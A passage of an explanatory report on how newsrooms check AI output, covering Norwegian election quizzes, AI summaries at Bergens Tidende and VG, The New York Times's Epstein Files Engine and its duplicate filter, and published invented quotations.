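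Liu (2026) reports more encouraging results in *LLMs as a Jury*, after giving four models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the same exam questions. All four agreed on the same wrong answer for 0% to 4% of the mathematics questions, depending on the test, for 3% of the graduate-level science questions, and for 14% of the questions on a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Liu concludes that agreement between models is a good sign that an answer is right in mathematics, where wrong answers tend to differ, but a weaker sign where models share misconceptions. A party's position on the wealth tax seems closer to general knowledge than to competition mathematics.

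Asking a single system twice is a poorer check. The preprint *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed data from 53 students who had put difficult science and mathematics questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times each. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a science question at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. Ding also found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers, but this finding is based on few questions.

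The highest published correlation between models' errors is the hardest to apply to quizzes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some of this correlation comes from forecasting itself, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Quizzes differ because a party programme already contains the answer, or at least the best evidence for it.

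None of these researchers tested how often two systems misread the same party programme. Shared errors might be rarer than in exams because the systems are given the text, or more common because an ambiguous sentence could mislead both. Both systems could also write "working capital" and leave out the same issue, and comparing their answers would not reveal the problem.

A journalist can check for hidden errors by looking up a random sample of the answers on which the systems agree. In the example with shared errors, they agree on 900 positions and are wrong on 50 of these. A sample of 50 answers would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one error. If she finds one, she knows that agreement isn't enough for this task and that she should look up the rest too.

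### The projects that managers shelved

In January 2025, the managers at TV2, VG and Dagbladet still expected to offer chatbots that would answer voters' questions about politics and could replace the quizzes. VG's manager said he would be surprised if VG didn't have one, and Dagbladet's manager thought his newspaper needed one because he assumed everyone else would have one. They were confident partly because of chatbots that had answered questions about the American presidential election two months earlier. VG's chatbot had answered about 100,000, and a TV2 chatbot with the face of one of its news anchors had answered about 70,000.

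By the end of the summer, all four newsrooms had shelved their plans for AI-powered quizzes because the systems weren't accurate enough. A chatbot had been good enough for a foreign election, but VG's manager suggested that the Norwegian one was harder because Norway has more parties and readers asked more detailed questions about their own politics. Voters didn't seem very interested either. NRK's early tests showed that people would rather choose from a list of options than describe their political interests in their own words.

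Caution about accuracy was reasonable. Before Germany's federal election in February 2025, researchers tested AI tools that tell voters about party positions. TU Dortmund's *TU Team Investigates Error Susceptibility of AI Voting Aids* reports that the tools' answers sometimes differed significantly from the party programmes and depended heavily on what the user typed.

NRK and TV2 had also hired outside companies to develop live fact-checking of political debates. NRK first imagined showing the results to viewers, then settled for a tool for its presenters, but even that didn't work well enough. The system couldn't identify the claims that mattered. NRK's manager estimated that a debate contains perhaps 300 claims, of which journalists would consider three worth checking.

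A system has to be very selective to find the three claims worth checking among 300. Suppose it recognises 90% of the claims worth checking and ignores 90% of the others. In one debate, it would flag about three important claims and 30 unimportant ones, and the presenter would have to sort through more than 30 alerts while moderating live. NRK has since worked on getting the technology to assess what NRK calls "fact-check worthiness". TV2 had hoped to let viewers use the technology on their phones but dropped the idea. Its manager said the technology was "simply not good enough for us to use it for anything".

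NRK had a similar problem with TikTok. It wanted to search a large number of election videos for misleading narratives and foreign influence. A person would still have had to check each of the AI tool's results, and NRK's manager pointed out that staff could no more go through 10,000 AI-generated fact-checks than 10,000 videos. The project instead analysed which parliamentary candidates got the most engagement.

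After the election, the managers were less enthusiastic about using AI in this way. In January, Dagbladet's manager had called the election an important opportunity to test AI, but in October he said they had been afraid of creating services that would "trifle with democracy". NRK's manager said he now had a clearer idea of what AI and journalists were each good at. All four managers were surprised and relieved that their competitors hadn't done more.

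### The Catch-22

The title of Reisjå and Løvlie's paper refers to a circular problem they see in these newsrooms. An editor relies on experienced journalists to catch AI errors, and journalists gain that experience by doing work such as reading party programmes and reporting on tax debates. If AI takes over much of this work, fewer journalists will develop or maintain the knowledge, and the newsroom will become less able to supervise the tools it depends on. They base this argument on Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation".

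The interviews provide good evidence that checking depends on expertise. The intern missed "working capital" because she didn't know the economic debate, and a colleague who knew it noticed the phrase. The quiz makers also said that errors were hard to spot in subjects they didn't know well. There is some evidence that AI encouraged newsrooms to do without expertise, since TV2 gave an important part of its election coverage to an intern with AI tools. But the researchers say only that inexperienced people "might not" have got such jobs without AI, and newsrooms gave interns difficult jobs long before ChatGPT.

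The gradual loss of expertise is a prediction. Nobody tested the journalists' skills before and after they started using AI, and ten months would be a short time to see a decline. The intern said she had never known much about economic policy, so her case doesn't show a loss of knowledge. The prediction is plausible because researchers have measured a loss of skill among doctors who worked with AI, but the quizzes don't establish it.

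AI could also make Dagbladet's quiz maker a better checker, if he uses the time it saves him to learn a subject. He said that the newspaper's tool for drafting short news stories from other outlets' reporting left him more time for his own journalistic projects. But he also uses AI for the initial research on those projects, so he may skip some of the reading through which reporters usually learn.

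The study is small, with only one quiz maker from each newsroom. The journalists reported their own errors, and the researchers didn't compare the finished quizzes with the party programmes. The first author, Reisjå, was on leave from her job as a journalist at NRK during the study and had previously worked at VG. She says this helped her gain access and trust, but acknowledges the risk of bias. Løvlie had no connection to the interviewees. The most careful quiz maker in the study worked for NRK, which could reflect this bias, but the study also reports that NRK enlarged its quiz because it expected help that it never received.

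The researchers chose an election because they expected journalists to be especially careful during one. If errors get through during a campaign, they argue, errors probably get through at other times too. But the campaign kept TV2's political reporters busy with other work. In a quieter month, one of them might have made the quiz or had time to check it, so it isn't clear that errors are least likely during an election.

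### Two views of control

Dodds and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion in the Netherlands, where journalists described "controlled change" and didn't see AI as a threat to their professional authority. Reisjå and Løvlie found much of the same caution in Norway. All four newsrooms had guidelines and had trained their staff. They also required a person to approve AI-generated content before publication, with any exceptions clearly marked, but TV2's quiz still contained errors.

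Part of the difference may come from what the researchers asked about. The Dutch interviews took place in 2023, when newsrooms were still experimenting, and dealt mostly with plans and principles. One Dutch editor-in-chief put accuracy before speed, saying "Fast is second." By 2025, the Norwegians had a finished product to discuss, and the intern could explain that she hadn't had time to work the way she preferred. Editors in both countries may have agreed that accuracy comes first.

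The Norwegian managers tested the chatbots, found them inaccurate and kept them away from voters. The quizzes got less scrutiny as AI projects, because journalists used AI only as a tool behind the scenes. Reisjå and Løvlie suspect that grand plans distracted the managers from the risks of such everyday uses. The quiz makers weren't very worried either. Those from NRK, VG and TV2 were convinced that AI hadn't changed their content. The intern compared her tools to "a kind of complicated search engine", although AI had written the question about working capital. Only Dagbladet's quiz maker said he didn't know how AI had affected the result.

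Managers also differed in what they wanted from AI. A Dutch innovation director advised newsrooms to base their use of AI on their objectives and strategy, "not just on opportunities". The Norwegian managers considered getting more employees to use AI a goal in itself. VG required its journalists to run new ideas past an AI service before discussing them with a colleague, and regularly measured what share of them were using AI at the same time. That share reached a record 60% during the election, against a target of 80%. The study mentions no comparable count, at VG or elsewhere, of the errors that journalists caught or missed.

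## Machine-written summaries checked by the reporter who wrote the story

At Bergens Tidende, a regional daily in Norway, the reporter who wrote an article also checks the AI-written summary of it. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, describes this process and tries to estimate how much time it takes. He is a professor at the University of Bergen and runs a research centre on media technology. He questioned Bergens Tidende, its owner Schibsted (a media group that also owns VG), and Fjell-Ljom, a small local paper in Røros. He discloses that Schibsted and Bergens Tidende help fund his centre and that he is preparing a grant application with Fjell-Ljom. None of them had measured how long the checking takes, so the newsroom times below are estimates by people with a stake in the tools.

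Bergens Tidende's reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. The newspaper doesn't currently let AI write them, but once a story is finished, an AI tool writes a summary. The reporter checks it, then an editor does. The newspaper's development editor guesses that about one summary in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the summary leaves out what the reporter considers the most important point. He says the summaries have kept improving with the models, though Trattner doesn't name the models.

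The reporter has just spent hours deciding what matters in the story, so she can notice almost at once if the summary leaves out the main point. An editor who reads only the summary might see nothing wrong with it.

The reporter checks the summary against her own article, so she won't catch errors that were already in the article. If she misheard a figure in an interview, the summary will repeat it and she will approve it. NRK offers its journalists a similar tool built on OpenAI's technology and warns them that it is not a fact-checker, according to the Reuters Institute's *How Norway’s public broadcaster uses AI-generated summaries to reach younger audiences*.

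As far as Bergens Tidende knows, it has never published a critical mistake in one of these summaries. The paper would probably hear about a glaring false statement, but readers who see only the summary can't complain about what it leaves out.

In September 2023, VG published an AI summary saying that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot, Trattner recalls in a companion essay, Social Europe's *AI Didn't Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking*. A photographer had in fact taken pictures of him posing as a Viking, and the AI had got the meaning of one word wrong. VG's sports editor apologised. VG kept using AI for summaries and was using GPT-4 in 2024, according to WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers. Trattner writes that an editor now reads every summary before publication at the papers he works with.

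### How much time the tool saves

The time the tool saves depends on how long people spend on its output:

**net time saved = time to write by hand − time to check and correct**

The development editor estimates that a reporter needs three to five minutes to write a short version by hand. Checking the AI's version takes her between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and the editor's review adds another one or two. Depending on the story, using the AI can save much of the time or take longer than writing by hand.

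| Minutes per story | Slow to write, quick to check | Middle of the ranges | Quick to write, slow to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Reporter's check | a few seconds | 1 | 2 |
| Editor's check | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| **Net time saved** | **about 4** | **1.5** | **−1** |
| **Net time saved if an editor also reads hand-written versions** | **about 5** | **3** | **1** |

Trattner concludes that for the person who wrote the story, checking a summary takes less time than writing one. Even the least favourable estimates support this, at two minutes to check and three to write. If the editor's time counts too, the tool saves no time once the two checks together take as long as writing the summary would.

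But an editor may well want to read a hand-written summary too. If that takes the same one or two minutes, the editor's time cancels out, as in the last row. Trattner doesn't report whether Bergens Tidende's editors used to read the hand-written summaries. At the middle estimates, the saving is twice as large if they did as if they didn't.

It is unclear whether the development editor's times include corrections. If they don't, and each correction takes the four minutes needed to write a summary from scratch, correcting one summary in ten adds an average of 24 seconds per story. This reduces the middle saving from 1.5 minutes to 1.1. Reporters would have to rewrite about 38% of the summaries to lose the whole saving, so the length of the routine check matters more here than the occasional bad summary.

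Under the middle estimates, the whole newspaper would save between 23 minutes and an hour a day. This modest saving assumes that reporters would otherwise have written all the summaries themselves. If a story would have run without a summary, the newspaper gains one, but the reporter spends extra time checking it.

Checking less carefully is the easiest way to increase net time saved, because the formula doesn't include the errors that remain. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 60-word summary takes 15 seconds to read once, so a check of "a few seconds" can hardly be more than a glance. NRK's guidelines call for a "line by line" review. Some NRK journalists still prefer to write the summary themselves.

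Newsrooms that judge AI by the time it saves may overlook this. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* reports that time saved was the most common measure of AI's success, at 42%, in a study of 448 newsrooms by WAN-IFRA and the consultancy FT Strategies.

### A second model as the first checker

VG publishes about 200 new articles a day, and for each one an AI model proposes a headline, search terms and other details. A second model checks these suggestions first, and a journalist then checks those that pass. In some newsrooms, an editor checks them too. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system.

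Trattner sums up the order of checks as the cheapest checker first and the people responsible for the story last. If the rejection rate at VG is also one in six, and the first model tries again after each rejection, it needs about 240 attempts a day to produce 200 acceptable suggestions. The second model then spares journalists from checking about 40 rejected attempts. If those rejections are justified and each check takes a minute, that would save journalists about 40 minutes a day.

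It would be easy to read "one in six" as the first model's error rate, but the share of rejections depends on three things:

**share rejected = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f***

Here *e* is the share of attempts that are bad, *c* is the share of bad attempts that the second model catches, and *f* is the share of good attempts that it rejects by mistake. Trattner's figure gives only the left-hand side, about 0.17, and very different situations can produce it. In these invented examples, the second model always rejects 100 of 600 attempts:

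| | Bad attempts | Bad ones rejected | Good ones rejected | Bad ones among the 500 that journalists see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak checker, few errors | 40 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Weak checker, many errors | 200 | 90 | 10 | 110 |

In the last case, the second model rejects 100 attempts, the same number as the perfect checker in the first case, but 22% of what reaches journalists is bad. The number of rejections also doesn't measure how serious the faults are. A headline that is too long for the front page would add one rejection, as would one that accuses the wrong person of a crime, and Trattner doesn't report the reasons for the rejections.

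The figure does show that the second model intervenes often. To learn whether it intervenes correctly, Schibsted could ask journalists to grade a mix of rejected and accepted suggestions without telling them which are which. The two models may also miss the same errors, as may have happened with the systems that Dagbladet's quiz maker compared by hand.

A good first checker also leaves fewer errors for later checkers to find, so their attention may drop. In his Social Europe essay, Trattner worries that an editor who has found nothing wrong for a month will miss the one error in a thousand. At Bergens Tidende's pace of up to 20 stories a day, an error that rare would turn up about once every 50 days. The editor there reads summaries that the reporter has already corrected, so she has even less reason to expect a problem. Trattner offers no measurements of this effect in newsrooms, but he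 points to aviation, where US regulators recommended in 2013 that airline pilots do more manual flying because automation had weakened their skills.

### "Surprisingly common" and "almost never"

Johanna Johansson, who works in Schibsted's AI unit, told Trattner that "hallucinations are surprisingly common." Bergens Tidende's development editor wrote to him that they "almost never" occur. Trattner thinks both can be right, because Johansson was describing AI-generated content in general and the editor was describing summaries of articles the reporter has just finished.

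He suggests two reasons for the difference but says he can't tell how much each contributes. AI may make fewer mistakes on narrow tasks, and people who know the material may find the remaining ones faster. The second reason explains why checking is quick at Bergens Tidende, but not why hallucinations seem rare there, because a knowledgeable checker should notice more of them. Either the development editor is right and the task is easier, or reporters who check for only a few seconds are missing some hallucinations.

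Fjell-Ljom's experience suggests that summarising isn't always such a safe task. In *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*, an opinion piece she wrote with a colleague at the paper, Vold (2026) writes that its staff have used AI on more than a hundred stories since January. The models invented quotations, mixed up dates and sums, lost important context and drew conclusions with more certainty than the sources justified. Several times, when staff asked for a summary of meeting minutes, the answer contained quotations, although the minutes had none. The content of these quotations wasn't exactly wrong, but nobody had said them.

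A finished news article may be easier to summarise than minutes, because a journalist has already put the main point first and attributed the quotations. The models may differ too. Fjell-Ljom tried ChatGPT and Gemini before it built its own tool, which runs models from the French company Mistral on a computer in the newsroom. The editors chose local models partly to protect their sources, and accept that these aren't always as good. The models also stay the same until the editors replace them, so what the editors learn about their errors continues to apply until then.

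The invented quotations became less of a problem after the editors had the model check the quotations in its own answer. Vold doesn't report by how much. An ordinary text search could do part of this job more reliably, since it would flag any quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the minutes. The editors say they prefer fixed rules to generative AI wherever rules are enough. They also admit they haven't yet built a set of tests to rerun whenever they change a model, a prompt or a procedure.

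### Checkers who didn't write the text

Trattner contrasts Bergens Tidende with offices, where the person checking a text often didn't do the work behind it and first has to find out what a correct answer would look like. He cites a survey by researchers at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp, which asked 1,150 US employees about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't. Employees estimated that each piece took nearly two hours to deal with.

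Workslop can save time for the sender but lose time for the organisation as a whole. If a manager saves an hour by having AI write a report, and a colleague then spends two hours working out what is wrong with it, the organisation loses an hour, though the manager may sincerely report a gain. Trattner's Social Europe essay mentions another poll, of more than 2,000 American workers in spring 2026, in which 57% of managers said they had already had to fix or redo a colleague's work that relied too heavily on AI.

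His other main example fits the contrast less well. Workday (2026), which sells business software, announced that rework takes up nearly 40% of the time AI saves employees. HCAMag's *AI productivity gains offset by rework costs, study finds* puts the figure at roughly 37%, from a survey of 3,200 employees and leaders in November 2025. Workday defines rework as fixing mistakes, rewriting content and double-checking the output of "generic tools", which could easily include people checking answers they had requested themselves, about subjects they knew well.

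Bergens Tidende does better on a similar measure only if the editor's time is left out. At the middle estimates, the reporter's check takes 25% of the four minutes the AI saves her, and the two checks together take 63%. The comparison is rough because the surveys rely on employees' own estimates and mostly concern longer documents. The newspaper's advantage is that each check is short and the person doing it already knows what the story says. These figures also don't measure how tiring the checking is. Trattner mentions a Georgia Tech researcher who argues that catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden that cancels out the gains.

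Some newsrooms have people who didn't report the story check the AI's text. At the Dutch newspaper AD, editors select press releases about road closures, prizes and similar local news, and an internal tool based on OpenAI's models rewrites them. elger.fm's *De redactie van het AD laat AI dagelijks honderden nieuwsberichten schrijven* reports that the editors check each text with the original press release beside it on the screen. The editors lack a reporter's knowledge of the story, but the press release is short and complete, and the tool is only allowed to use that source. AD publishes some weather reports and power cut notices without an editor's check, but it produces these with fixed templates because a language model might hallucinate.

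CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes a plan in which a specialist uses a chatbot to turn reporters' material into articles and then checks the facts. The plan is meant to let reporters spend more time gathering information and less time typing. The specialist can compare the article with the reporter's notes, but only the reporter knows what she saw but didn't write down.

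The Daily Beast, an American political tabloid, tried using AI to write "cheats", its 150-word summaries of news stories. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that an error got through despite the experiment's guardrails.

The publisher Mediahuis is experimenting with a process that leaves people even less involved in the writing. In *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting* (Tobitt), the company's head of AI strategy explains that agents would choose stories from a database of sources, write them, and check them for legal problems and factual errors. A person would then review and publish the result. In February 2026 she spoke of "very encouraging results" but gave no error rates. With no reporter to ask about a doubtful sentence, the reviewer would have to check it against the sources.

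## Searching three million pages at The New York Times

On 30 January 2026, the US Justice Department released about three million pages of files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who died in prison in 2019 while facing federal sex-trafficking charges. Two weeks later, some two dozen New York Times journalists had reviewed about 3% of the material, according to The Root's *What NYT Journalists Are Finding in The Epstein Files*. They couldn't read all the files to see what a summary left out, as a reporter can with her own 900-word article.

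To search the rest, the Times built the Epstein Files Engine, an agent that responds to reporters' questions with short reports citing the documents. Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Epstein Files Engine* how the agent worked and how reporters used it until mid-June. The first question was put to a prototype on 1 February. For the next week, the newspaper's AI team ran reporters' questions through it and pasted the results into a shared document. From 9 February, reporters could use it themselves. The paper doesn't name the language model that wrote the queries and reports.

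### From a question to a published story

Suppose a reporter wants to know what the files contain about a certain banker, and how much of it is new. She types the question in plain English, and a language model translates it into queries in SQL, a language for searching databases. The paper's sample has three queries. In plain words, they ask for:

- every page of the release that contains the banker's name or a variant of it, except pages that a duplicate detector has flagged
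- every Times article that contains his name, newest first
- every headline with his name in an internal feed of other outlets' headlines about Epstein

The Engine runs each query separately, and the model turns the results into one report with citations and a section on existing coverage. The reporter then reads the original documents cited and does further reporting. For example, if an email mentions a meeting, she might check flight logs for the trip, as the Reuters Institute suggests in an article on how newsrooms searched the files.

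The archive and the headlines help her judge only roughly whether a finding is new. The sample query for other outlets searches only headlines, so if a rival newspaper named the banker only in the body of a story, she might wrongly believe she had an exclusive. The archive query searches the full text of Times articles, but someone still has to compare those articles with the finding, because an article can name the banker without mentioning the payment she found.

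Reporters also asked for unreported financial transactions, timelines of contact between two people, and coded language in Epstein's emails. Between 9 February and mid-June, more than 100 journalists asked the Engine 4,500 questions.

### The warning about statistics

The Times told its reporters not to trust statistical claims, to treat the Engine's reports as fallible, and to verify findings against the cited documents and always add original reporting.

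Nguyen and colleagues give no reason for the first caution, but an invented example shows how a count could go wrong. The Engine reports that the banker appears on 200 pages, but 40 of them are repeat copies, 30 are newspaper clippings, and 20 concern another man with the same name. That leaves 110. The query also missed 35 pages that refer to the banker only by his initials, so the right number is 145. The reporter could open any of the 200 pages and find the name on it, so checking the citations would not reveal that the total is wrong.

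Searches for famous names in the Epstein files were misleading because the release contained old press cuttings and repeated mentions, according to Al Jazeera's *طوفان وثائق وإبطاء محسوب.. كيف تعاملت نيويورك تايمز مع ملفات إبستين؟*, an Arabic article on The New York Times's work with them.

The model can also write the wrong query and get a plausible number from it. Nguyen and colleagues cite Spider 2.0, a 2025 test of how well AI agents query large company databases, in which the best agent solved 21.3% of the tasks. Newer models probably do better, and searching for a name is simpler than much of what companies do with databases. But a reporter who can't read SQL can't easily tell when a query has counted the wrong thing.

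Even a correct count describes only the documents the Justice Department released, not Epstein's life. According to CBS News, the department removed some of them after publication to fix redactions (the black boxes that hide names and other details). If the files contain more of the banker's emails from one year than from the next, he may have written more that year, or the department may have released more of them.

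### What happened to the leads

The newsroom produced about 60 targeted reports with the Engine, and at least 20 of them contributed to published articles. The subjects included politics, finance, sports and Epstein's childhood.

The figure of 20 out of 60 doesn't measure the Engine's accuracy. Many of the queries that led nowhere concerned living people and unproven allegations, and a newspaper can drop such a lead even if the Engine found the right document and summarised it perfectly. Other leads may have been old news or too dull to print. The paper doesn't report how many queries failed because the Engine made a mistake.

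Nguyen and colleagues argue that the newspaper's verification standard "worked precisely because most leads did not survive it". The rejected leads show that reporters weren't simply publishing what the Engine gave them. But as with the headlines that VG's second AI model rejected, we can't tell from the number of rejections what share of errors the reporters caught. To estimate that, someone would have to check the published articles for errors that got through.

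### What a citation can establish

A citation lets the reporter check that a document exists and contains the words in the Engine's report. This protects well against hallucinations, but only for people who open the document. Writers in several professions have published quotations without checking them against a source, and few people in the survey by Lee and colleagues described looking up the sources an AI tool had cited. Times reporters had training and a great deal to lose, so they probably checked sources far more often, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure this.

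Some reporters tested the Engine and asked whether an irrelevant result meant it was inventing things or reading text beneath a redaction. The authors say it was doing neither. The reporters had reason to ask, because people were sharing videos online in which AI appeared to uncover hidden names. Al Jazeera reports that the Times scanned every page for recoverable text under the black boxes and found none, so the names in those videos were hallucinations.

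A genuine document can contain a false claim, or an innocent one that looks bad out of context. OPB's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026) cautions that appearing in the files does not indicate wrongdoing. George Zornick, an editor at the Guardian, told the Reuters Institute that AI could misinterpret context or overstate someone's connection to Epstein. The reporter therefore has to read enough of the document to know who wrote it and why. In one case, the Engine searched the files for writing similar to an anonymous document in order to identify its author. Its citations could show that two passages resembled each other, but not that the same person wrote both.

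No citation can show that the Engine left out nothing important. The reporter could verify every sentence about the banker and never learn of an email that would have changed the story. A relevant page can go missing at several points:

| Stage | Why the page is missing | How a reporter might discover it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The department withheld or removed it | Another document refers to it |
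| Text extraction | Software misread the name on a scan | Search for other words likely to be on the page |
| Name search | The page has only initials or a nickname | Search for initials, places and dates |
| Duplicate filter | The detector took the page for a copy | Repeat the search with flagged pages included |
| Report | The model left it out when summarising | Read the full list of search results |

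Journalists found gaps of the first kind by hand. When the department published an earlier batch, NPR reporters counted the pages and documents to see whether anything was missing, Stephen Fowler said in an interview carried by WSHU (2026). An NPR reporter also told KIXE, a public television station, how the team noticed that records were missing from the later files. An FBI list showed that the bureau had sent one claim to a field office for further investigation, but the reporters could find only one other mention of that claim.

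A BBC listener exposed a limit of the name search when she found the email behind a major story about the former Prince Andrew by searching the files for initials, shortened names and places. A search for his full name might not have returned it. Kirsten Danis, the Times's senior investigations editor, described the files to the Reuters Institute as a "vast dark cave" in which it is hard to find anything without knowing what to look for. The Times's reporters didn't depend on matching names, because they had other ways to search, including a semantic search that finds pages by meaning.

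### How the duplicate detector worked

The department had released many pages more than once, under new reference numbers or as slightly crooked scans. Without a filter, the reporter might have read the same letter repeatedly or mistaken a page from an old court file for a discovery. Nguyen and colleagues built a tool called Diff to detect these copies.

Diff represents each page as a list of 449 numbers. Of these, 384 capture the meaning of the text, 64 capture the pattern of light and dark in an image of the page, and one is a constant. It then finds the most similar other page and scores the pair. If both pages have text and an image, the score is:

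**similarity = (text similarity + visual similarity + 1) / 3**

Diff flags a pair as duplicates if it scores at least 0.92. The text and visual similarities, each at most 1, must therefore add up to at least 1.76. If two pages look identical, a text similarity of 0.76 is enough. This helps explain why Diff matched copies of the same form filled out on different dates, since the layout and most of the words stay the same.

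After the busiest part of the investigation, the researchers tested Diff on a sample of 400 pairs, which one person labelled. They measured two things:

**precision = true duplicates flagged / all pages flagged**

**recall = true duplicates flagged / all true duplicates**

At the threshold of 0.92, Diff found 86% of the true duplicates (recall), but only 28% of the pages it flagged were true duplicates (precision). The first four columns below come from the paper, with page counts rounded, and the last two are calculated from them.

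| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Pages flagged | Flagged but not true duplicates | True duplicates not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 82,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| **0.92 (used)** | **0.28** | **0.86** | **630,000** | **450,000** | **30,000** |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 2,680,000 | 2,500,000 | almost none |

The 450,000 pages are about a sixth of the release. The figure is rough because the sample was small and the person labelling it couldn't judge blank or fully redacted pages, which made up an estimated 18% of the total. Depending on how those pages are counted, precision could be from 0.21 to 0.43. Recall could be from 0.59 to 0.83, always below the headline figure of 0.86. Even with a precision of 0.43, about 360,000 of the flagged pages would not be true duplicates.

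### Pages that reporters may never have seen

Many of the 450,000 pages closely resembled another page. The researchers count only exact copies as true duplicates, so the detector's false positives include repeated forms, similar types of record, and copies of the same page with different redactions, which they call near-duplicates. The paper doesn't report how many of the flagged pages were versions of the same page and how many were different documents.

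A reporter can learn more from two versions of a page than from one if different parts are redacted. Suppose the department released a memo twice, with a black box over the banker's name in one copy and over the date in the other. Nguyen and colleagues describe such pairs as the most useful near-duplicates and also the easiest to miss. Yet their sample query drops every page that Diff has flagged. If Diff flagged the copy with the legible name, a reporter searching for that name would find neither copy, because the query would drop one and the name is covered in the other.

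The paper doesn't measure what reporters missed, so it is an inference that useful pages were hidden in this way. The number of hidden pages may also be well below 450,000. The paper doesn't explain which page of a flagged pair the Engine kept. If the flagged pages came in separate pairs and the Engine kept one of each, half of them would still have been searchable. The model also wrote new queries for each question, and some may have included flagged pages.

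Abu-Fadel (2026) gives a more favourable account in *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool*, an article she edited from an AI draft. She writes that the filter helped identify pages with different redactions so that reporters could compare them. Diff can do this, but the paper's examples come from the sample that the researchers labelled afterwards.

The researchers set the threshold by hand during the investigation, partly in response to reporters' feedback on the Engine's answers. They wanted to catch as many copies as possible so that new information would stand out, which was a reasonable aim in a week of breaking news. But the feedback was bound to be one-sided, because reporters would complain if the same letter came up six times and could not complain about a page they never saw.

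With the stricter threshold of 0.97, Diff would have wrongly flagged about 30,000 pages instead of 450,000, but it would have left about 120,000 more copies in the search results. A reporter can skip a copy in a few seconds, but she could miss the story if a page is hidden. The Engine could also have avoided much of the problem by grouping similar pages under one result instead of dropping them, so that the reporter could still open the others.

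### Estimating what a search misses

The recall of 0.86 applies only to finding duplicates. A reporter would most like to know what share of the documents relevant to her question the Engine found, and 0.86 doesn't measure that. She can estimate the precision of a search by reading the cited pages and counting how many are relevant. Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on pages she hasn't seen.

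One way to estimate it is to have a colleague search for the same thing by other means. Suppose the Engine finds 40 relevant pages about the banker, the colleague finds 30 with keywords and her knowledge of the case, and 20 pages are on both lists. The Engine found 20 of the colleague's 30 pages, so its recall is about 67%. The total number of relevant pages is then roughly:

**(40 × 30) / 20 = 60**

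Together the two searches found 50 different pages, so about 10 are probably still missing. As with the two AI systems that Dagbladet's quiz maker compared, the result is too optimistic if both searches tend to miss the same things, such as handwritten notes and nicknames.

Nguyen and colleagues report no such tests, though a few would have been enough to give the Times an idea of what the Engine tended to miss.

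### Tools that lead to sources

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an AI agent is most useful to a newsroom as a way to explore its source material and archive, "not an autonomous writer". They think its value lies in helping journalists ask better questions and giving them evidence they can verify independently. In its Online News Association award entry, *The New York Times’s A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, the newspaper similarly promises to use AI "never as an author" and to treat its output as leads.

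The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because the Engine also wrote reports, and a smooth summary of the banker's emails could mislead a reporter just as a finished article could mislead a reader. But the reporter can open the documents with one click and has more work to do before anything is published, so she has a good chance of finding out if the summary gets an email wrong. A reader of an AI-written article usually has neither the documents nor a reason to look for them.

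Links to sources don't guarantee careful checking, however, as the errors in TV2's election quiz showed. They are also much more useful for catching false statements than omissions, because a reporter who follows the Engine's citations sees only the documents it selected.

Another of the newspaper's tools, Cheatsheet, may make skipped documents easier to notice. Reporters upload a set of documents, and the AI summarises or scores them in a spreadsheet. They used it, for instance, to score more than six million words of Donald Trump's speeches for signs such as rambling. A conference programme published by NLGJA (2026), an association of LGBTQ journalists, contrasts Cheatsheet with a "black box" chat interface. If every document has its own row, a reporter can see whether the tool has skipped one, although it can still give a document the wrong score.

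Freedman (2026), who helped build the Engine, wrote in the description of a talk he gave in April that AI is in many ways "not useful, or even actively harmful" to journalism. He also credited it with stories that would otherwise have been impossible to tell.

The evidence that the Engine helped comes from the people who built it. They describe its use in detail and acknowledge several limits, including that they studied one investigation at one newspaper. They had no comparison group of reporters working without the Engine, and they didn't test whether the archive and the headlines made it work better. Danis's team started with a list of about 30 names and years of earlier reporting, so it might have found some of the stories anyway. The builders also don't say how many errors the Engine's reports contained, so a newsroom that copied the design wouldn't know how often to expect one.

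The Times has since extended the approach to other collections, including about 155,000 pages of UFO documents from seven countries. In late July, it combined its agents in a single tool called News Agent. Abu-Fadel notes that no one has independently measured the tool's accuracy yet, and that the Times hasn't disclosed which models it runs on.

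## Invented quotations and court citations that passed their authors' checks

A quotation is one of the easiest things in an AI tool's output to check, because you only have to open the source and look for the words. In 2025 and 2026, a former editor-in-chief, reporters at two news organisations, a writer of a book about truth, and lawyers at two American firms published or filed quotations or citations that nobody had properly checked. At least two of these people had already described the same problem to others.

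### Peter Vandermeersch's newsletter

Peter Vandermeersch edited two leading newspapers, *De Standaard* in Belgium and *NRC* in the Netherlands, and then ran the Irish business of Mediahuis, the group that owns *NRC*. In 2025, Mediahuis made him its fellow for "Journalism and Society", and from October he wrote a newsletter about threats to journalism, including AI.

In March 2026, *NRC* reported that 15 of his 53 posts contained quotations, dozens in all, that weren't in the articles and studies he cited. Seven of the people quoted confirmed that they hadn't made the statements there or, as far as they could remember, anywhere else. Fintan O'Toole cites these findings in his Irish Times column *Once one of the most influential people in Irish media* (2026).

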